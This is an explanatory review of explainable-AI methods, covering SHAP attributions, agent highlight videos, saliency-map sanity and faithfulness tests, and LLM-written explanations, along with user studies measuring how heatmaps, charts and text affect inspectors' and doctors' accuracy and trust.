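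Duplicate sensors cause another problem with the second way. If the machine in the example had three sensors reporting the same vibration, each would get about 8 points and temperature would get 25. Temperature would then be at the top of the chart, even though the machine and the forecast were the same. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves the general rule that an input keeps only 1/m of its credit once m − 1 other inputs carry the same information. When the researchers added redundant inputs to the data for two malware detectors, the detectors performed as well as before, but credit moved away from the inputs they used, closely following the 1/m rule. The researchers also prove that an unused input's value can change from positive to negative between two valid datasets.

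Rankings are especially fragile. If two related sensors share a fixed total of 30 points, any point one gains, the other loses, so a small change in the data can swap their order. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. An operator should therefore give little weight to which of two related sensors ranks first.

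### From single predictions to a summary plot

A manager may want to know what a model relies on in general. The simplest chart has one bar per input, showing the average size of that input's SHAP values over many cases. But very different patterns can produce the same average. For example, in a group of 100 machines, low oil pressure might add 2 points of risk to every machine, while a loose belt adds 40 points to 5 machines and nothing to the rest. Both inputs average 2 points, so their bars are the same length.

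A SHAP summary plot keeps the individual values. It has one row for each input and one dot in that row for each machine. The more the input raised a machine's risk, the further right the dot sits. Dots that would overlap pile up, so the row bulges where many machines have similar values. Oil pressure would appear as a single bulge at 2 points, and the belt as a large bulge at zero with five dots at 40. The colour of each dot shows whether the input was high (red) or low, so if the red dots are all on the right, high readings raise the risk.

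*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) made such a plot for a model that predicted deaths from American health survey data. High blood protein mattered little on average, but a long tail of red dots showed that it greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. Someone reading only a ranked list would have had no reason to check those people.

However, the plot doesn't connect the dots that belong to the same machine, so it can't show whether the five with loose belts also ran hot. Problems with the underlying values also carry over to the plot. If duplicate sensors split the credit, each gets its own row, with smaller values than a single sensor would have.

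### Clips of an agent's behaviour

Charts of inputs work less well for a system that makes a long series of decisions, such as a robot that moves pallets around a warehouse. Nobody can watch what it does in every possible situation, so researchers pick a few short clips of its behavior. The usual method for picking them applies to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. Such an agent often keeps a Q-value for each action, its estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action now.

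*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes an algorithm named HIGHLIGHTS, which scores the importance of a situation s by the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In an empty aisle, the robot's best action might be worth 50 and its worst 48, so the situation's importance is the difference, 2. At the edge of a loading dock, the values might be 50 and 10, so the importance is 40. While the robot runs in simulation, the algorithm keeps a fixed number of the most important situations, replacing the least important whenever a more important one comes up. It also saves what happened just before and after each situation, and the user sees the result as a short video. The user would learn little from ten clips of the same dock, so another version compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the video and keeps the more important of the two.

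Highlight videos leave out the ordinary behaviour between the chosen moments. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the measures used to choose highlights favour extreme moments, which suits high-stakes uses. But *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that the videos of two agents could look similar despite a large difference in ability. For example, two robots may behave alike at the dock while one of them wastes hours in the aisles. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested ways to display its own highlights and found that users sometimes failed to understand which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to show.

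The Q-values are also the agent's own estimates. If the robot has never learned that a wet floor is dangerous, it will give every action there about the same value, and the algorithm will leave that situation out of the video, even though a safety reviewer would need to see it.

### Text written from attribution values

A loan applicant is unlikely to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means, so developers increasingly use a language model to turn the values into text. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They calculated SHAP values for a prediction and picked the three largest. They then gave the language model these values, the applicant's details, the averages for approved applicants and instructions for writing a short account. One account gave the length of the loan as the main factor against the applicant,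 at 48 months compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants.

The text leaves out every input below the top three unless the language model adds it. It can also get the top three wrong by misstating a value, reversing the direction of an effect or changing the order of importance. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models write texts about 400 unfavourable decisions on credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission. The table shows how often each language model was right.

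| Language model | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Errors of direction are the most serious because they can lead someone to fix the wrong thing. In 86% of them, the text presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. These errors are hard to notice because they sound sensible. In the promotions data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability. More women than men had that much experience, so the text gave the correct direction of the most important factor for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

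Some errors came from the task itself. The researchers assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted risk of failing was above 10%, so a student could be over the limit even though the main factors all pointed towards passing. This was true of a third of the students. When asked to explain the decision, two of the models presented strengths as risks, and wrote "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class. A developer could probably prevent some of this by allowing the model to write that no main factor counted against the person.

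More capable models made far fewer errors, so newer ones may do better still. Software can also catch mistakes before anyone reads them, since the correct values are in a table. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model extracted each value, direction and rank from a finished text. A simple program compared these with the SHAP table, and the language model then rewrote the text to correct any mismatch. Of 100 texts, 30 had errors at the start, 6 after one revision by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3 after another.

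He and Martens deliberately started from the worst of four batches, so the usual gain would be smaller. They also tried adding a second critic to make the writing flow better, and in one such design 28 of the texts still had errors at the end. Sentence order normally conveys order of importance, so edits for style can easily change the meaning.

Text about photos is harder to check than text about a SHAP table, because there is no table of correct answers to compare it with. In *XEdgeAI*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025) built an inspection system for mobile devices that combines heatmaps with sentences from a language model that can process images. The sentences can name the defect, which a heatmap can't do. Text about a SHAP table can also misrepresent the model, even if it matches the table perfectly, because the table itself may not be faithful to the model.

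### Heatmaps that ignored the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that any faithful method should pass. The first replaces a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heatmap should change. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed. Plain Grad-CAM passed, as did the simplest method, which colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would affect the score.

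Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, which multiplies a measure of sensitivity by the pixel's own value, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The underlying numbers had changed, and positive and negative values no longer matched the originals, but a person looking at the picture could have missed the change.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them, so that it learned no real connection between image and label. On a picture of a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. They compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without using the network. People believe these maps because the outline of the object looks like a good reason for the label.

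A failure may be due as much to the test images as to the method. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, almost any heatmap will highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. The original result still shows that a sensible-looking heatmap is not evidence of faithfulness. Passing does not prove faithfulness either, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong region.

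### Scores that depend on the test

Later researchers have tried to measure how faithful a heatmap is. In a deletion test, software removes pixels in order, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the network's score after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should drop early, so a low average score is good. An insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high average is good.

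Grad-CAM can do well on these tests. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM's deletion score on 200 photos of hand signs was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for removing pixels at random. The heatmaps contained information about the network, but beating a random order doesn't show that they found all the important regions.

Jia and colleagues got less reassuring results on wafers. They trained four kinds of network and paired each with a heatmap method suited to its design. When they replaced the deleted pixels with zeros, Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on three of the networks, and a method based on the network's internal attention values scored 0.211 on the fourth. When they replaced the pixels with a blur, the order of the networks reversed, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either method as more faithful.

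RISE, which uses random masks, scored about 0.1 on every network, better than all the specialised methods. This may be partly because RISE, like the test, blacks out pixels and records the network's score, so the two measure nearly the same thing. Jia and colleagues suggest using RISE offline to check heatmaps made by faster methods, which seems reasonable as long as the engineer tries more than one way of filling in the masked pixels.

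*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, finds that test results also depend on how large the deleted pieces are and on whether the test tracks the score for the predicted class or the correct one. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that different tests often rank the methods differently, and that a deliberately wrong heatmap named Fake-CAM can outscore the best real ones. It attributes the problem to the altered photos, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Tests of numerical charts have similar problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one common test checks whether the values add up to the prediction, which SHAP passes by design however it divides the credit.

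### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a network that relies on a feature they already know about. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a faint watermark on 80% of their dog photos and only 20% of their cat photos, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. These networks learned to use the watermark. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Other networks were trained on photos where the watermark was equally common on both animals from the start, or on photos without it.

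All five heatmap methods in the study highlighted the watermark, whichever network they were applied to. Whether the test photo had a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how strongly they highlighted that area, while how the network had been trained accounted for at most 3%. An engineer who saw the watermark highlighted would conclude that the network was using it as a shortcut, and would be wrong about two of the three kinds of network.

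Grad-CAM was not one of the five, and there is some evidence that it does better. In an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to rely on a small marker in the corner of its training images. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on that corner in 100% of test images with the marker and 92% of those without it, compared with 96% and 56% for a simpler heatmap method. The 92% is more convincing than the 100% because nothing in the corner of those images stood out, and the network could still use the marker's absence as a clue.

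A factory could run this kind of test on its own photos before giving heatmaps to inspectors. An engineer would add a small mark to most of the pictures of scratched parts, train a second network on them, and compare its heatmaps with the original network's on the same marked photos. If both networks' heatmaps highlight the mark, the method is responding to the picture rather than to what the network learned.

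## What heatmaps do for inspectors and doctors

Automated tests of heatmaps, such as deleting pixels and recording the network's score, are a poor guide to how useful the heatmaps are. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reports that the test results typically differ from what happens when people work with the heatmaps. Researchers therefore have to test a heatmap with inspectors or doctors to find out whether it helps them.

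### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photos, on a screen modelled on the factory's own. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component.

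Every worker saw an AI's quality score, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it was right. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time without finding a single defect. Senoner and colleagues therefore measured balanced accuracy, which gives faultless and defective boards equal weight:

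balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faultless boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

The worker who approves everything scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, which is no better than guessing.

| Circuit boards | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
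| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0. Workers took about five seconds per board with or without it.

Without the heatmap, workers did worse than the AI alone, mostly because they each overruled about 13 of its correct predictions. With the heatmap, they each overruled about 3, and 73% scored higher than the AI. They still missed about two defects each, nearly all of which the AI had flagged, so some under-reliance remained.

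Workers with heatmaps followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, so the heatmaps seem to have helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones. A general rise in trust would have led them to accept more of the wrong predictions too.

The evidence on wrong predictions is limited, though, because the AI's scores imply that it was wrong on only five boards, missing two defects and flagging three good boards as defective. The difference between 86.4% and 96.9% is therefore about half a board per worker. Senoner and colleagues found it statistically significant (p = 0.007), so other workers would probably show a similar difference on the same five boards. But the test compares workers, so it doesn't show whether heatmaps would help with other AI mistakes. These five mistakes may also have been easy to catch, since workers caught most of them without a heatmap.

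The sample of workers was small as well. All 56 workers available in one shift took part, and the researchers analyzed results from 48, excluding six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. Defects were also more common than in the workers' normal job, where long runs of good boards might make people less attentive.

It is also unclear why the heatmap helped. A worker who sees a low score knows that something may be wrong with a board, but not where. The heatmap narrows the search, but a plain arrow might have done the same without explaining anything about the AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence that inspectors benefit from being shown where to look than that people need to understand an AI's reasoning.

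### Lung lesions on chest X-rays

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. The AI was weaker here and found only five of the seven.

| Chest X-rays | Radiologists with score only | Radiologists with score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
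| X-rays with lesions identified | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

Balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points, with an interval of 1.1 to 8.3. Since the radiologists identified the same share of lesions with and without the heatmap, the gain came entirely from X-rays without lesions. The figures imply that the heatmap reduced a radiologist's false positives on these 43 X-rays from about 14 to about 10. That could save some healthy patients an unnecessary scan.

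When the AI was wrong, however, radiologists with heatmaps overruled it less often, by 6.9 percentage points. The AI was again wrong on only five images, so this gap is about a third of an X-ray per radiologist, and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it. If we treat all 565 judgements of those five X-rays as independent, the true effect of heatmaps on how often radiologists overruled the AI could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 1 point. This range is rough because everyone judged the same five X-rays. It is too wide to show that heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching the AI's mistakes, but it suggests that they didn't bring the improvement seen in the factory.

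The heatmap seems to have made radiologists rely on the AI more in general. They agreed with it on about 35 of the 50 X-rays without the heatmap and about 39 with it, and the extra agreement included some wrong predictions. The greater reliance helped because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays and the radiologists had been too quick to suspect a lesion. With a less accurate AI, the same change could have lowered their accuracy.

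The two groups may have differed because the workers could check the heatmap more easily. Anyone who knows the product can see whether a component is missing from an empty spot the heatmap colours on a circuit board, but a radiologist shown a faint shadow on a lung still has to decide whether it is a lesion. A heatmap is also less likely to help with a lesion the AI has missed, because it may not colour that area. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments also differed in other ways, including the accuracy of the AI.

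The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, although its participants also saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI.

### Chocolate bars and misplaced boxes

Neither of these experiments varied whether the heatmap marked the right place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) did vary the accuracy of the marking in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, using an imaginary chocolate factory. Participants saw an AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay", and then had five seconds to judge a photo of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". Instead of using a real AI, the researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes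 themselves so that they could control each kind of mistake.

The researchers ran two experiments, each with 30 people from a university's pool of volunteers. The table shows the results of the second experiment, in which every fault was a fracture, the hardest kind to see.

| Verdict and box | Errors without box | Errors with box | Seconds without box | Seconds with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly "faulty", box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
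| Rightly "faulty", box on a good bar | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Wrongly "faulty", box on a good bar | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Rightly "okay", no box | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrongly "okay", no box | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 | 3.0 |

A box on the fault removed nearly all errors and more than halved the time people took. When the fault was elsewhere, a box on a good bar almost doubled the errors. The other differences in error rates were too small to distinguish from chance. Across all trials, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, because they marked the fault far more often than they missed it.

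Müller and colleagues tracked participants' eye movements to find out why misplaced boxes did so much harm. When a fault lay outside the box, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds and looked at the fault in 54% of trials, compared with 2.6 seconds and 75% when they had no box. Many seem to have checked the box, found a good bar and decided that the whole mould was fine. The same habit helped when the AI had raised a false alarm, because there was no fault to find and they finished a second sooner.

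In the trials with misplaced boxes, the AI's verdict was right, and participants who answered "okay" overruled it, apparently because the reason given for it looked wrong. So a bad explanation can cause under-reliance as well as over-reliance. This matters for real heatmaps because they are often coarse.

Correct explanations can also do harm. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI explanations in a medical setting, found that explanations helped people when the explanation and the AI were both right or both wrong. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was correct, the explanation misled people into agreeing with the AI. For instance, a heatmap might mark a real shadow on a lung and so make a wrong diagnosis of that shadow more believable.

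The chocolate experiment gives a rough estimate of how often boxes must mark the fault to reduce errors overall. Among faulty moulds that the AI catches, a box on the fault prevents 30.8 errors per 100 and a misplaced one adds 24.8. The break-even point is therefore 24.8 / (30.8 + 24.8), or about 45%. In the experiment, boxes marked the fault in 82% of these cases.

This estimate assumes that people would treat the boxes the same way regardless of how reliable the boxes were, which is unlikely. Müller and colleagues cite older research in which people relied more on visual cues that were usually right, and so made more mistakes when a cue was wrong. A low average error rate may also not be good enough for a company if the faults its inspectors miss are dangerous.

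Both effects were smaller in the first experiment, which used several kinds of fault, most of them easier to see. A well-placed box cut errors from 19.3% to 5.0%, and a misplaced one raised them from 17.2% to 27.4%. The effects were probably smaller because people who can spot a fault at a glance need the box less and are less likely to miss a fault outside it.

The participants weren't professional inspectors, and no one was going to eat the chocolate they inspected. When the box was misplaced, a few participants hardly searched the rest of the mould, while others searched it thoroughly. Training might change some of this behaviour, but the experiments didn't test that.

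### Boxes or example images

A heatmap or box shows where the AI found its evidence. Another kind of visual explanation shows a typical image of the diagnosis for comparison. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2024 chest X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists who saw the important features marked were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those who saw typical examples.

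Of the study's 220 physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in emergency or internal medicine. Each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six and wrong about two. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes gave the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those who saw example images. When the advice was wrong, the two groups were correct in only 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

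Boxes also saved about four seconds per X-ray, but physicians may otherwise have spent some of that time checking. The researchers measured how quickly physicians matched their diagnosis to the AI's, and boxes sped this up whether the AI was right or wrong. They called this "simple trust", though it is a measure of reliance rather than an attitude. Physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was did not detectably differ between the two kinds of explanation, so the effect would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone.

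No group received a diagnosis without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the boxes were better than a diagnosis alone. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand to imitate a high-performing AI. Real heatmaps may be placed less accurately, and the chocolate experiments suggest that this could cancel some of the benefit.

### Sleep recordings

The sleep-scoring study mentioned earlier, in which explanations raised professionals' trust in an AI that finds brief awakenings, had only eight participants. That is too few to estimate precisely how much explanations raise trust or how common misplaced trust is. One of the eight seemed to trust the AI too much, but the true share among such professionals could be from less than 1% to about 50%.

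The explanations included more than a heatmap. Participants could see how confident the AI was, the threshold it used to report an awakening, and, for each awakening, which parts of the recorded signals had counted most towards it within a one-minute window. Any of these might have raised their trust.

The study also varied when participants got the AI's help. Sometimes they had it from the start, and sometimes they scored the recording alone and then used the AI to check their work. When they used it as a check, the explained version improved the median accuracy for individual awakenings by about 30% compared with the black box. But this took longer, and most participants preferred to have the AI from the start. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

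Checking afterwards may work better because people have already committed to their own answers and can compare them with the AI's. But accuracy is hard to judge in this task, because experts often disagree about what counts as an awakening. Part of the evaluation used the same clinical standard that the AI was trained on, so anyone who moves towards the AI's answers will tend to score higher on that part, even if another hospital would have marked the recording differently. The researchers therefore also compared the scores with a consensus of several annotators.

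### Trust and accuracy can change separately

Heatmaps and similar explanations often make doctors say they trust an AI more. This happened in four of the seven studies of medical images that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed. In one of the seven, by Evans and colleagues, pathologists saw which areas of an image had led to a confident or an uncertain prediction. About 70% agreed that the explanations increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed.

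These answers show little about whether the doctors made better diagnoses. Müller's review reports that heatmaps have often raised people's reported trust without improving their decisions. Similarly, Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that annotations made the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study more confident in their diagnoses but not detectably more accurate.

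Trust can also fall for a good reason. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used an AI to judge how far a cancer had spread and described their reactions to several kinds of explanation. They trusted the AI most when its explanation followed clinical reasoning. An explanation that let them check individual lesions gave them only basic trust. Their confidence rose when it matched what they saw and fell when it exposed a mistake. A developer who wanted the highest trust rating might drop this explanation, although it helped doctors find errors.

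### What 68 studies of heatmaps found

Müller's review covers 68 studies of how heatmaps affect people's performance, which she collected in February 2024, before Senoner and colleagues published their results. In 47 of these studies, some people worked without a heatmap, so its effect could be measured. Of those 47, 55% found at least one comparison in which heatmaps improved performance, 30% found at least one in which they worsened it, and 70% found at least one in which they had no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a study could find a benefit under one condition and harm under another.

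This count does not measure how large the effects were. Müller included small studies and studies with weak methods, and only about half of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 62% used members of the public, and only 9% used experts in the subject of the images. There is therefore much less evidence on professional inspectors and doctors than you would expect from the number of studies.

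The results depended on the task. Heatmaps helped less often when people judged the image itself, as an inspector does, than when they judged the AI, for instance by predicting its answer or looking for a bias in it. When people judged the image, heatmaps usually helped only if the AI's prediction was correct; when they judged the AI, heatmaps usually helped only if the prediction was incorrect.

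The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, because their gain came from accepting more correct predictions. The factory workers were an exception, since they also became better at rejecting wrong ones. The pattern suggests that heatmaps are more useful to developers looking for an AI's mistakes during testing than to inspectors trying to catch them on the job. If a heatmap highlights the background of a photo, a developer has found a fault in the network, but an inspector still has to work out whether the part is scratched.

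Müller also found that the choice of heatmap method made surprisingly little difference to performance. The position of the box had a very large effect in the chocolate experiments, but those compared a box on the fault with one deliberately placed some distance away. Real methods may often differ less than that. Many of the studies also used everyday photos that people could classify without being shown where to look.

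People seem to benefit much more consistently from AI help than from explanations of the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broad review, found positive results in 76 of 87 studies that compared people working alone with people helped by AI, but explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

### Who benefits from being shown where to look

Checking the place a heatmap marks takes some skill, and how much depends on the fault. When Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit boards to people recruited online, the heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as it had for the factory workers. The recruits had no experience with the product, but a brief tutorial was apparently enough to let them check the marked places. With moles or X-rays, an untrained person can see the marked spot and still not know what it means.

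People who are already skilled at a task may gain little from computer-generated marks, or even do worse with them. Müller and colleagues describe research on mammograms in which marks helped less able readers but made the most able ones less accurate. In luggage screening, marks helped most when the target was hard to see or the screener was inexperienced. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study, only the doctors who weren't radiologists clearly benefited.

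Heatmaps should therefore help most with faults that people would otherwise overlook but can recognise once they look in the right place, such as a missing component on a crowded circuit board. Even then, the heatmap has to highlight the right place most of the time, and inspectors have to keep searching when a highlighted place looks fine.

The design of the mark affects that search. In another experiment that Müller and colleagues describe, people looked for tumours in medical images. They found more of the tumours inside a marked area and fewer of those outside it when the mark was a complete circle than when it was a dashed circle or a pair of bars. If a company makes its heatmaps more eye-catching, its inspectors may therefore catch more of the marked faults and miss more of the others. To notice this, the company has to count marked and unmarked faults separately.

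## What charts and written summaries do for users

An inspector can check a heatmap by looking at the spot it marks. A chart of SHAP values, which divide a prediction among a model's inputs, is harder to check because the reader has to know what the numbers mean. Even data scientists misread these charts and overlook problems in them.

### Six problems for data scientists to find

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task for 11 others at a large technology company. Each participant got data from the 1994 American census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool for inspecting the model.

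Five participants used SHAP charts for one model. The other six used a viewer for a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The viewer plots these curves directly. The two models were about equally accurate.

Participants answered questions about the charts, and Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as noticed if someone expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more tests.

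| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| A tenth of the high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Education appeared twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Federal workers were split among three names for the same job category | 1 of 11 |

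Participants could notice the first problem without any chart and needed only general experience to notice the second. Close study of the charts would have helped most with the other four, but participants noticed those in only 11 of 44 chances. Yet on average, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The false ages made the model predict unusually high incomes for people aged exactly 38. One participant saw this spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". The chart showed the model's predictions accurately, but the participant accepted the model's mistake as a fact about incomes. Another participant trusted SHAP partly because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right".

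The charts also used different scales. Many participants didn't notice and so misjudged how much each input had contributed. Two participants instead made little use of the tools, one because they could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores.

No one did the task without a tool, so we can't tell whether the charts made people less alert or just failed to help them.

### Charts with the labels scrambled

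Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

People who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence in the model, as they should have. But they found the explanations about as reasonable as the other group did and were about as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds of people rated the model's readiness highly.

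Few participants could say what the charts measured. Only 5.6% accurately described the score on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the scores at all, and many of that half thought the scores were the model's predictions. Others repeated the label on the axis, so some of them may have understood more than they wrote.

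People who felt surer that they understood the charts tended to be better at reading them (r = 0.49), for example at naming the third most important input. But someone can read a chart correctly and still not realise that it shows a fault. People who had used machine learning for longer and people who read the charts more accurately both tended to think the model was less ready for use.

Participants who used the interpretable model's viewer read its charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users read theirs. They were also more sceptical of the model when the labels were scrambled. This gives some support to Rudin's case for interpretable models, although the two tools also drew their charts differently.

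### The same values as a chart or as text

If data scientists struggle with these charts, other users may do better with sentences. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced SHAPstories, which are short narratives that a language model writes from SHAP values. In one survey, 79.0% of people found the stories easier to understand than SHAP charts, 72.1% found them quicker, and 85.3% said they would be more likely to use them. The stories also gave 79.4% of people more confidence. One respondent thought they would help business users "trust the model's output more easily".

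In a pilot study from *LLMs for XAI* (2024), 20 people saw both bar charts and texts for the same predictions. Twelve preferred the texts, four preferred the charts, and the rest had no preference. If neither format were more popular, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The researchers had also chosen the best-rated texts from an earlier stage, which gave text an advantage. Participants rated the texts higher for helping them know when to trust the algorithm, but these ratings don't show that they actually knew when to trust it.

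*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested whether people actually understood explanations of a program's cancer risk estimates. Some participants saw SHAP charts, while others saw a simpler explanation as either a chart or text. The simpler method replaces one of the patient's details with a baseline value and reports how much the predicted risk changes. Participants had to name the most important detail and choose the correct meaning of the percentages.

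Users generally said they understood and trusted the text more than the SHAP charts, but the test showed no evidence that they understood it better. The text and the charts also used different methods, so the preference may not be due to the words alone.

These comparisons suggest that text makes people feel they understand more and raises the trust they report. The comparisons provide little evidence about whether text helps people make more accurate decisions.

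### More confidence without more accuracy

Language models can also explain their own answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. A long explanation from a colleague may be a sign of careful work, but a language model can write one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

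In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students chose an answer alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each step.

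| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students were more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. When the AI was wrong, students were right about 34% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation, so the explanation did not help them catch mistakes.

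The explanation was a heatmap in one half of the experiment and a few lines of text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the other. The table combines the two, so it does not show the effect of text alone. The explanation always came last, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

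A second experiment tested text and heatmaps separately. Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups and gave everyone ten difficult puzzles. The group without AI help got 24.6% right. The other four saw answers from an AI that was right on six of the ten puzzles, and they averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding text, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option made no detectable difference to the students' accuracy.

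Students who saw the text corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The differences between groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). The text and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so the format may not have caused the difference.

### Reasons that readers could check

Text did much better on questions written in words. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI, ChatGPT-5, again got six right.

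| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and the AI's written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
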